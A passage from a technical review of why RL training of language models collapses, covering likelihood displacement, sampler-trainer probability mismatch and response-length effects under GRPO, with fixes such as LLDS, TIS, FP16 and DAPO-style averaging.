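Deng and colleagues propose a regulariser called LLDS, an extra cost that applies when a correct response becomes less likely. For each token, let *d* be its log-probability under the previous policy minus its log-probability now, so that *d* is positive if the token has lost probability. LLDS adds up *d* over one action, meaning the text of one turn. If the total is positive, the cost is the sum of the positive values only:

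$$L_{\text{action}}=\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k d_k>0\Big]\sum_k \max(0,d_k)$$

For three tokens with *d* = 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the total is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.4. If the last token had instead gained 0.5 (*d* = −0.5), the total would be −0.1 and there would be no penalty. The regulariser covers only rollouts with an advantage of zero or more, so the policy can still move away from wrong answers. It also has no effect in the first update on each batch, when the two policies are still the same. These runs made two updates per batch, so it could act only in the second.

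With LLDS, none of the four models collapsed. If the regulariser had no effect, the four collapses among these eight runs would all fall on the runs without it only one time in 70. Average accuracy over seven question sets also rose:

| Model | GRPO (percent) | GRPO with LLDS (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
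| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 |

A variant that protects the final answer less raised the 3B base model to 44.0 percent, because the model learned to search more than once. The GRPO scores are the ones Jin and colleagues published for their last stable checkpoints. Part of the gain probably comes from the longer training that a stable run allows.

The regulariser's weight also mattered. On the 3B instruct model, training collapsed around step 200 without LLDS and around step 220 with a weight of 0.01, but stayed stable past step 500 with a weight of 0.2. Changing this one setting changed the outcome, which is good evidence that LLDS prevents collapse. It is weaker evidence for the explanation behind LLDS, because LLDS also keeps the policy closer to its previous version and gives correct responses more weight.

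In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use almost the same fix but explain the collapse differently. They penalise a token in a correct response when its importance ratio has fallen below 1. Their 3B instruct model scored 44.2 percent, practically the same as with LLDS. In their account, importance ratios fall towards zero, so the gradient on good tokens vanishes and the policy can't recover them. Deng and colleagues instead describe an exploding gradient. Both explanations could be right, about different tokens, but the fix's success isn't evidence for one over the other. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen tokens.

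### Removing the text after an improbable token

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on single-turn mathematics and reused each set of rollouts for 1,024 updates. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned faster and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average importance ratio of tokens in wrong responses fell sharply.

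They then looked for the updates responsible. They marked any token in a wrong response whose ratio had dropped below one in 10,000, and excluded different parts of these responses from training:

- excluding nothing led to collapse;
- excluding only the marked tokens also led to collapse;
- excluding the text after the first marked token kept training stable, even if the marked tokens themselves stayed in;
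- excluding the whole response kept training stable as well.

The marked tokens do little harm because GRPO multiplies each token's update by its own ratio, which is tiny for them. Their small ratios do not reduce the updates to the tokens that follow. Suppose a response begins with a token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00005, and the next token is certain to follow it under both the old and the current policy. The second token has a ratio of 1, so GRPO updates it at full strength. But the current policy almost never writes the first token, so it almost never reaches the second. Multiplying the two ratios to account for the whole prefix would give the second token a weight of 0.0001, so its actual update is 10,000 times too large. Clipping cannot correct this, because it checks each token separately.

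This is the clearest causal evidence of the group, since the runs differed only in which tokens they trained on, but it applies to a narrower range of runs. When Tian and colleagues used four updates per set of rollouts, as many ordinary recipes do, no token crossed the threshold, so their explanation cannot explain collapses in such runs.

The clipped run is also hard to reconcile with the sweep by Song and colleagues. The run's product of staleness and learning rate was about 10⁻³, some 320 times the level at which their models collapsed, yet its accuracy only levelled off. The two studies used different models and batch sizes, and the collapse threshold evidently does not carry over from one to the other.

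The final method excludes a whole wrong response if any of its tokens crosses the threshold. Across five models, this removed between 0.2 and 4 percent of tokens on average. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 48.0 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for ordinary GRPO, and training took 18.1 hours instead of 23.7.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, found a similar remedy for models that write and run code while solving mathematics problems. Training was smooth with one turn, but with several turns the gradient spiked and performance collapsed. The code interpreter's output differs from the text the model learned in pretraining, and after reading it the model samples improbable tokens more often. These tokens become part of the context for the next turn. In a wrong response, a token that was improbable when sampled can later have a very large importance ratio, and clipping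 does not limit its update.

Their filter discards every rollout with a "void turn", which contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical cases are half-written code and repetitive text. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the filter with several alternatives on AIME 2024:

| Treatment | AIME 2024 (percent) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 |
| Exclude the least probable tokens | 23.3 |
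| Exclude the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 |
| Stop at a void turn but still train on the rollout | 26.1 |
| Discard rollouts with a void turn | 50.5 |

The scores for the unstable alternatives are the best reached within 1,000 gradient steps. Stopping at a void turn but still training on the rollout gave little benefit, so most of the gain came from discarding these rollouts. As in the masking experiment, excluding only the suspicious tokens was not enough.

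### One task, several fixes

Wu and colleagues tested several of these fixes on the same search task. They also tried their own, CalibAdv, which makes three changes at once. It reduces the penalty on a search step according to how many of its documents also appeared in successful rollouts. At the answer step, it scales up positive advantages until they match the negative ones. It also supplies the tag that opens each reasoning passage, so that the policy no longer trains on it. The table gives the step at which each run collapsed, out of the total:

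| Model | GRPO | SimpleTIR | LLDS | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 205 | 65 of 205 | No collapse | No collapse |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 40 of 205 | 54 of 205 | No collapse | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 292 of 410 | 310 of 410 | No usable checkpoint | No collapse |

In an independent team's tests, LLDS worked on two models and failed on the third. SimpleTIR's filter only delayed the collapse, probably because a search agent can produce gibberish in the same turn as a valid query, and the filter would let that turn through. Deng and colleagues found that the share of valid searches hardly changed while entropy surged.

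In the GRPO runs, outputs first turned into mixtures of letters and symbols and later into repeated words, and entropy rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to negative advantages outweighing positive ones. But this imbalance was present for almost all of training, including the long period when the outputs were still fine, so it cannot by itself explain when a run breaks down. CalibAdv also changes three things at once, so its success does not show that restoring the balance was responsible for the improvement.

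Search agents can also fail in other ways. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists explanations that include suppressed correct behaviour and a fixed template used regardless of the question. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), the score dropped because the model stopped answering, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same. Keeping correct text likely would not obviously help in that case. Differences between the sampling and training software are another possible cause, and none of these experiments rules them out.

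### Whether single-turn mathematics is at risk

Likelihood displacement also occurs without tools. Deng, Ren and colleagues ran the one-update test on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Many correct answers gained little probability, and some lost it. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, a model asked to count the odd primes below 30 listed the primes correctly, but then left 29 out of its list of odd numbers and answered 8 instead of 9.

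This slowed learning, but they report no collapse. Penalties helped on balance, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 percent when trained with them and 39.8 percent without them. Sparing only the tokens that the theory identifies as harmful raised the average to 41.9 percent. In the one-update test, sparing the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the theory seems to pick out the right tokens.

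*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains models only by penalising wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B both improved on their starting points and often matched or beat models trained with PPO or GRPO. Training on penalties alone can therefore work without causing a collapse, but the collapse under heavier penalties in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* suggests that penalties are not always harmless.

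Tool use probably makes displacement more dangerous because it makes responses less likely to begin with. Deng and colleagues found that the likelihood of a response fell with each additional round of search. In single-turn mathematics, the closest evidence for this kind of collapse is the masking experiment, which needed very stale rollouts and unusually loose clipping. A direct test would add LLDS to a single-turn recipe that reliably collapses, such as the asynchronous setup of Song and colleagues. If displacement is the cause there too, correct answers should lose likelihood before the reward falls, and LLDS should prevent the collapse.

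## Experiments on sampling and training software that disagree about probabilities

Some runs collapse even though refreshing the sampler after every update keeps their rollouts from ever being stale. One suspected cause is training-inference mismatch, in which the sampling and training software assign different probabilities to the same token despite having the same weights. It was the cause named most often in the failure reports that Pan collected.

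### Why the two programs disagree

A sampler generates many responses at once, one token at a time, while a trainer has the finished text and can process all of its positions in parallel. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that modern frameworks pair a fast inference engine such as vLLM with a separate training engine such as FSDP because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute. When they compared two engines on the same weights, some tokens had probability 1 in one engine and 0 in the other.

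Most differences are far smaller and come from rounding, which depends on the order of additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if you add from left to right, but 101 if you add the two small numbers first. According to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even two correct engines that run the same kernels (the small GPU programs that carry out each operation) can differ, because inputs of different shapes change the order of additions. In worse cases, the engines use different precision or have separate bugs.

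The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses 7 bits for a number's precision. FP16, an older format, uses 10, as Turing Post explains, but covers a narrower range. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart in BF16 and 0.016 apart in FP16. Rounding a logit of about 20 to BF16 can move it by up to 0.06, enough to change a rare token's probability by about 6 percent.

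Such shifts can change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The sampler generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but after "states" the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

Mixture-of-experts models are more prone to disagreements between sampling and training software. Each layer of such a model holds many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, which then changes the inputs to every later layer. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two engines at 6,000 positions in text from each of two models. The log-probabilities of candidate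 tokens differed by more than 0.5 in 0.003 percent of cases for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and in 9.87 percent of cases for a mixture-of-experts model. The engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the mixture-of-experts model's 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8 percent of positions.

Quantizing the sampler's weights speeds up rollouts but widens the gap between its probabilities and the trainer's. In Verma's measurements, a quantized sampler changed the router's top-ranked expert 31 percent of the time and its set of eight experts 87 percent of the time, even though the router was not quantized. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch between an 8-bit sampler and a BF16 trainer grows with the size of the mixture-of-experts model.

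### How small differences compound

Suppose the trainer gives every token in a 10,000-token response 1.001 times the probability that the sampler gave it. The ratios multiply to 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000, so the trainer's probability for the whole response is about 22,000 times the sampler's. This is an extreme case, because every error has the same sign. If the errors have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel, and the two probabilities typically differ by a factor of only about 1.1.

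In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient error caused by this disagreement is at most a constant times the square of the response length. The limit is quadratic because each token adds its own error and also follows text to which the training software assigns a slightly different probability. The actual error may be well below this limit.

### Four failed runs and a few bad tokens

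Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, ran into the problem when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns. They report four failed runs in which, after a period of stable learning, the gradient exploded and the model collapsed. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 prompts, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶.

Some of these runs made four updates per batch, but others made only one, so they always trained on rollouts from the current weights (on-policy training). Staleness can't explain the on-policy failures, and the standard fixes that the team tried did not help. The gap between the engines became the main suspected cause, though the failures alone do not prove it. GRPO also penalised these agents for failed rollouts, which can make correct text unlikely.

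*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a summary of this and related work, reports that the gap between the engines was smallest on Nvidia's H20 chips, up to ten times as large on the L20, and larger still on the A100. A run that collapsed on L20 chips could become stable as soon as it resumed from a checkpoint on H20 chips. Changing the chips doesn't change the algorithm or the reward, so this is better evidence than the four failures. Liu and colleagues have since revised their post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures, so details from the original need some caution.

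Tool use may add to the risk because models generate more improbable tokens after reading a tool's output, and Lu notes that the engines disagree most on such tokens.

A response can damage training even when the average gap between its sampler and trainer probabilities is small. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model for text, images and audio, traces many of the model's failures to a few tokens in a response, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and only about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average. The rest of the response then built on that unlikely token. The number of responses with such a token rose together with entropy, the gradient norm and the overall mismatch, so the curves do not show which came first. The reward eventually fell.

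### Reweighting and discarding rollouts

The textbook correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by its probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. Tokens that the sampler produces too often then count for less. The token from *LongCat-Next* would get a weight of 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. But a token with probability 0.001 in the sampler and 0.5 in the trainer would get a weight of 500, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. Yao and colleagues therefore use truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps the weight at a constant, often 2. Masked importance sampling (MIS) instead discards anything with a weight above the cap.

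Either method can work on single tokens or on whole responses, and Li and Liu (2025) describe the trade-off. Correcting each token separately ignores that the text before it also came from the sampler, which causes a bias that can grow with the square of the response length. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response removes this bias, but the variance can then grow exponentially with length.

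A common compromise is to use the geometric mean of the token ratios. *P1-VL* (2026) uses it so that one threshold works for both short and long responses. In the earlier example, this turns 22,000 back into 1.001. But a mean can hide a single bad token. In a 1,000-token response that otherwise matches perfectly, the token from *LongCat-Next* lowers the mean only from 1 to 0.996. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, as *CARM* (2026) points out, since ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1. *CARM* instead averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, so the two errors add up.

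Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) puts the same kind of mean inside the training objective. Where GRPO has a separate importance ratio for each token, GSPO gives the whole response *y* to prompt *x* a single ratio and clips that:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/L}$$

Here *L* is the response's length in tokens. One odd token has little influence on the ratio, and Lu considers GSPO more stable than GRPO for mixture-of-experts models. But in Lu's version of the formula, both probabilities come from the trainer, so the ratio does not measure the gap between the engines. GSPO can make training less sensitive to that gap, but it does not correct it.

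Tests of these corrections have given different results. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS kept training stable even with quantized rollouts. The LongCat-Next team found that TIS and MIS delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps, probably because both methods limit large ratios, while the harmful tokens had ratios far below 1. TIS gives such a token little weight but leaves the text after it at full weight, and in the masking experiment by Tian and colleagues, the text after an improbable token caused the collapse. The LongCat-Next team instead adopted a filter on the absolute difference between the two probabilities at each token.

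Zhang and colleagues tried several corrections on Qwen3-4B-Base, which collapsed around step 300 without correction. Token-level TIS prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the model ended up worse than it did without correction. Three members of the team had also worked on the ByteDance post, whose experiments favoured MIS over TIS, according to Lu, so the later result is unlikely to reflect a bias against MIS.

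Yu, Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with three seeds for each method. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school arithmetic and averaged their accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (percent) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (percent) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
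| Exact ratio, no cap | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| MIS on whole responses | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

IcePop, from the Ring-1T team, drops tokens whose ratio is too high or too low; Lu gives 0.5 and 5 as typical limits. Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose CIS, which caps the weight at 1 + 2.3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability in the trainer. The cap is 1.23 at *p* = 0.9 and 3.07 at *p* = 0.1. It is higher for unlikely tokens because the same disturbance to the logits changes their ratios much more than those of likely tokens.

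On average, every uncorrected model finished above its starting score, so the table measures how much the corrections help accuracy and provides little evidence about whether they prevent collapse. The team's tests of badly chosen settings are more relevant to collapse, because they suggest that a poorly set correction can ruin a run that would have been fine without one. Lowering the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the smallest model's average from 31.40 to 8.88 percent. A version of CIS that also raised the smallest weights scored 6.01 percent. That version would give the token from *LongCat-Next* a weight of about 0.5 instead of 0.025.

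### Making the two programs agree

The alternative is to reduce the mismatch itself. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched both the sampling and training engines from BF16 to FP16. They report that this practically eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and model families, including a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. *Defeating the Trainer Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL* also found FP16 helpful, and studied the problem on a deliberately trivial task where the model earns the most reward by ending its answer immediately.

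Other teams had less success with FP16. Zhang and colleagues repeated their collapsing run in FP16, and it collapsed in much the same way. In the comparison above, FP16 changed average accuracy by less than 0.3 points on all three models. FP16 makes each rounding error about eight times smaller, but the sampling and training engines still add numbers in different orders and can still pick different experts. The reduction in rounding error may be enough for only some training recipes.

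BF16 rounding can also erase updates. Neighbouring BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a BF16 weight of that size leaves it unchanged after rounding. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that most updates are lost this way. If the trainer keeps more precise weights and sends the sampler a BF16 copy, the copy may not include changes that the trainer has already made.

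Agreement between the sampler and the trainer seems to matter more than precision. LMSYS found training more stable when both used an 8-bit format than when only the sampler did, even though this made the trainer less precise.

Routing replay records which experts the sampler used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. According to Lu, the DeepSeek-V3.2 team adopted this method. Measurements by Yu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it would reduce the mismatch but not remove it. At positions where the sampler and trainer chose the same experts in every layer, 4.51 percent of the log-probabilities still differed by more than 0.5, compared with 10.35 percent elsewhere. The 4.51 percent figure is about 1,500 times the share in the dense model. Different expert choices earlier in the text may account for some of the remaining mismatch, because the sampler and trainer had chosen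 the same experts throughout the preceding text for only 0.25 percent of tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues did not test this directly by forcing both to use the same experts.

Engineers can also make the sampling and training engines match bit for bit. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers checked every kernel in vLLM and in the training engine TorchTitan. With exact matching, a model reached a higher reward in fewer steps, but Lu reports that it ran about 2.4 times slower. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports exact agreement with minimal overhead, so speed may no longer be a strong reason to accept the mismatch.

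Even when the sampling and training engines agree, the probabilities from one of them may still vary randomly. Lu describes the KAT-Coder team's argument that a mixture-of-experts sampler gives noticeably different probabilities each time it scores the same text, and that this noise does more harm than the gap between sampler and trainer. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training crashed after 60 to 80 steps under two standard ways of obtaining the old probabilities, but remained stable when eight scores from the sampler were averaged. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the gap in place, so the result supports the view that noise can do harm on its own.

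### Lowering the learning rate after responses lengthen

Zhang and colleagues changed the optimiser and kept the sampling and training engines the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with one update per batch, so the rollouts were never stale. Both models' mean response length jumped around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The 4B model's validation accuracy collapsed about 200 steps later, just as the mismatch between the two engines' probabilities began to climb.

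Using a tenth of the learning rate from the start kept the mismatch low, but it also slowed the early, healthy part of training. Their scheduler instead halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step where the length surge occurs. For the 4B model, the surge came at step 110 and the interval was 204 steps. The rate therefore stayed at 10⁻⁶ until step 204, fell to 5×10⁻⁷, and reached its floor of 10⁻⁷ at step 816.

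This stabilised both models, as well as the FP16 run and a run with token-level MIS, which had both collapsed when the rate was held constant. But an interval of 250 steps only delayed the 4B model's collapse. On the 8B model, whose surge came at step 90, an interval of 160 steps worked best, and competition accuracy declined with an interval of 204.

The factor of 1.8 comes from just these two models. Shorter intervals of 125 steps for the 4B model and 100 for the 8B model did little harm, so the surge seems more useful for deciding the latest point for the first cut than for timing it exactly. A lower rate may also have only postponed the collapse, as it did in some of Song and colleagues' runs.

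### Cause, amplifier or symptom

A mismatch that grows while a run is failing could be a symptom of the failure. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on a mixture-of-experts model, that stopped learning at step 17. Agreement between its sampler and trainer did not fall below 0.95 until step 21. The team could not tell whether the disagreement had contributed to the collapse or reflected a policy that had moved far from its starting point.

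Zhang and colleagues regard the mismatch as an optimisation problem. In their runs it grew with the gradient norm, and lowering the learning rate suppressed it without any change to the software. They suggest that training can push the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. The experiment shows that the size of the mismatch depends on how training goes. It cannot show whether the runs would have collapsed without a mismatch, because every run had one.

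Yu, Zhao and colleagues use the word "amplifier" for a source of the mismatch rather than for the mismatch's effect on a run. They found that disagreement over experts amplifies the mismatch. Their uncorrected models still learned without collapsing, so a large mismatch does not always cause a collapse, at least when training on school arithmetic.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates the effect of the mismatch by using VeXact, a sampler built to give exactly the same probabilities as the trainer, and leaving the rest of the recipe unchanged. The first comparison trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B using REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM as the sampler, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept improving, to 0.753 and 0.534. A small dense model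 also trained much more stably with VeXact.

The second comparison used GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. With VeXact, training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on whether the old probability in the importance ratio came from the trainer or the sampler. When the trainer recalculated it, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the sampler supplied it, reward fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero. VeXact also kept training stable with two more seeds, and the pattern was similar on a second dataset and on a small Llama model.

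The token from *LongCat-Next* illustrates the danger of recalculating old probabilities in the trainer. Its old and new probabilities there are both about 0.01, so its importance ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. With the sampler's 0.4 as the old probability, the ratio is 0.025. But using the sampler's probability has a different problem, because the gradient improves the trainer's version of the model while the sampler's version generates the next rollouts. In the first ten steps of a run on school arithmetic, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, whereas none did with VeXact.

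The mismatch was therefore a cause of collapse in these recipes. The GRPO result is especially convincing because it held across seeds. Of the corrections compared with VeXact, the one that followed its reward curve most closely combined TIS with discarding whole responses on which the engines disagreed too much. Discarding responses according to how far the policy had moved since sampling worked less well. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities, the estimated distance between the old and new policies, a common warning sign, looked normal for the first 700 steps even though the reward was already falling.

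The learning-rate results are compatible with this. The mismatch distorts each update, and the learning rate sets how far the update moves the weights, so reducing either could prevent a collapse. If the distorted updates move the weights to a region where the engines disagree more, the mismatch is both a cause and a symptom of the collapse. Running Zhang and colleagues' 4B recipe with VeXact at the original learning rate would test this account. If the model still collapsed around step 300, that would show that the collapse does not require the mismatch.

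Stale rollouts and numerical mismatch between the sampling and training engines both cause a model to train on text sampled from a different policy, but they need separate remedies. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* found that clipping, which can control the effects of staleness, fails against numerical mismatch. Making the engines identical would remove the mismatch, but rollouts in an asynchronous run would still be stale.

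## Experiments on response length: answers that run on and answers that shrink to nothing

Zhang and colleagues used a surge in response length to decide when to cut the learning rate. Length can also grow because of the way GRPO averages its loss, and it can shrink until the model barely reasons.

### How averaging lengthens wrong answers

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.58, every token in the short answer receives −0.0058 and every token in the long one receives −0.00058.

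Suppose the two answers share their opening and split at a token where the model either states a result or keeps working, with probability 0.5 for each. The penalty on stating the result is ten times as strong, so the gap between the two logits moves by about 0.005*η* in favour of continuing (before averaging over the group). Both choices led to a wrong answer, and equal penalties would have cancelled out. When answers are correct, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger reward.

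In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both methods. Neither run collapsed, and length rose along with reward in both, but under GRPO it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed. On five test sets, wrong answers were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

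The bias also occurs in PPO code. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected divide by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. One of them is the code of *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so this division may be part of the reason Hu and colleagues' responses grew longer.

Two other experiments fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. The second result is weaker evidence, because hard problems lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones.

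### Useful length and wasted length

Longer reasoning is useful if it solves more problems. Padding adds text without adding correct answers, and a loop repeats the same text. A token limit can cut off any of the three. Raising the limit would let a sound solution finish if it needed more room, but a loop would keep repeating up to the new limit.

Plotting length separately for correct and wrong answers helps tell these cases apart. In a run reported by *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward penalised length only in correct answers, so it did not discourage long wrong ones. The curves come from a single seed.

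Padding can also come from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that when the team removed a length penalty from its reward, responses kept growing without limit, with no matching gain in correctness.

### Giving every token the same weight

*DAPO* averages over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each response first. If the group consisted of the two wrong answers above, every token would have a weight of 1/1,100. The team did this because very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original averaging barely penalised. In the paper's step-by-step ablation, the change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41 to 42 percent, but the team also credits it with more stable training and healthier growth in response length.

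Token-level averaging also has a drawback. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 100 tokens and six wrong ones of 1,000. GRPO's averaging gives both sides the same total weight, 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 for the correct answers and 6 × 0.58 = 3.46 for the wrong ones. With equal weight per token, the totals are 346 and 3,464, so penalties outweigh rewards ten to one.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a failure that the team attributes to this imbalance. The team raised the length limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and late in each stage the ends of responses became garbled. Wrong answers had lengthened much faster than correct ones and often reached the limit first, so large penalties accumulated on the later parts of responses. The team combined the two kinds of averaging, tightened its limits on gradients and importance weights, and stopped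 repetitive responses early. It made these changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

When a training recipe is already stable, how the loss is averaged may matter little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) took its final recipe, ScaleRL, and changed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Going back to per-response averaging changed the projected performance ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

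### Handling responses that reach the limit

*DAPO* first masked truncated responses, excluding them from the loss. Masking was the first change in the ablation and raised accuracy from 30 to 36 percent, three times the gain from Clip-Higher. It also made training noticeably more stable. However, masking removes the penalty for truncated loops as well as for sound solutions that were cut off, so the policy gets no signal to stop repeating itself.

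The team then added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length scores −1.5. The penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 percent.

ScaleRL limits response length by interrupting the model. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the system inserts a statement that time is up, and the model has to write its final answer. Replacing interruptions with a length penalty on correct answers did not improve performance.

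To cut off repetition loops, the *MiniMax-M1* team stops generation once 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99, because searching for repeated strings had missed too many kinds of repetition. Probability works better because loops reinforce themselves. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes measurements in which each repetition of a sentence makes the next one more likely.

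The long window makes the rule unlikely to trigger on normal text. Even if each ordinary token had a 99 percent chance of passing the threshold independently, 3,000 in a row would all pass only about once in 12 trillion times. But real tokens are not independent, and a model copying out a long table might trigger the rule by mistake. The rule also cannot catch gibberish, whose tokens are improbable. The team reports that the rule prevented instability, but describes no matching run without it.

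### Truncation as a warning sign

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that, with 768 responses per update, truncation rates of 10 to 15 percent typically came with a decline in performance that did not reverse without intervention. A plain GRPO run became unstable in this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In stable runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the truncation rate stayed below 5 percent for over 90 percent of training, and a larger model's rate stayed below 2 percent throughout.

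The team suggests that truncation does harm by leaving fewer usable responses in each batch, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Losing 15 percent of 768 responses leaves about 650, and ScaleRL reached nearly the same performance ceiling with batches of only 512. Truncation also removes the longest attempts rather than a random sample, which may matter more than the number lost. Alternatively, truncation may be only a symptom of a policy whose outputs are already getting worse.

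The 10 percent threshold does not apply to every task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with three different rewards, using three seeds for each. With a reward for exact matches only, the three runs ended with 9.7, 14.1 and 35.6 percent of rollouts truncated, yet none diverged. With the other two rewards, which gave partial credit for overlapping words, the truncated share fell to about 1 percent.

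The difference makes sense because under exact matching, finished wrong answers score zero, as truncated ones do. With partial credit, a finished wrong answer can still earn some reward, which encourages the policy to finish. The exact-match runs, which had high truncation, also learned less, but they did not collapse. They averaged 27.1 percent on held-out questions by step 180, compared with 30.5 and 30.7 percent for the other rewards.

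### Shorter answers without a collapse

A fall in response length, like a rise, is not conclusive evidence of collapse. In the best run by Jayadas and colleagues, accuracy rose from 9.2 to 35.2 percent while rollouts shrank from 6,435 tokens to 3,694, mostly because the agent searched less often. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), median length also fell in two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters trained on clean rewards.

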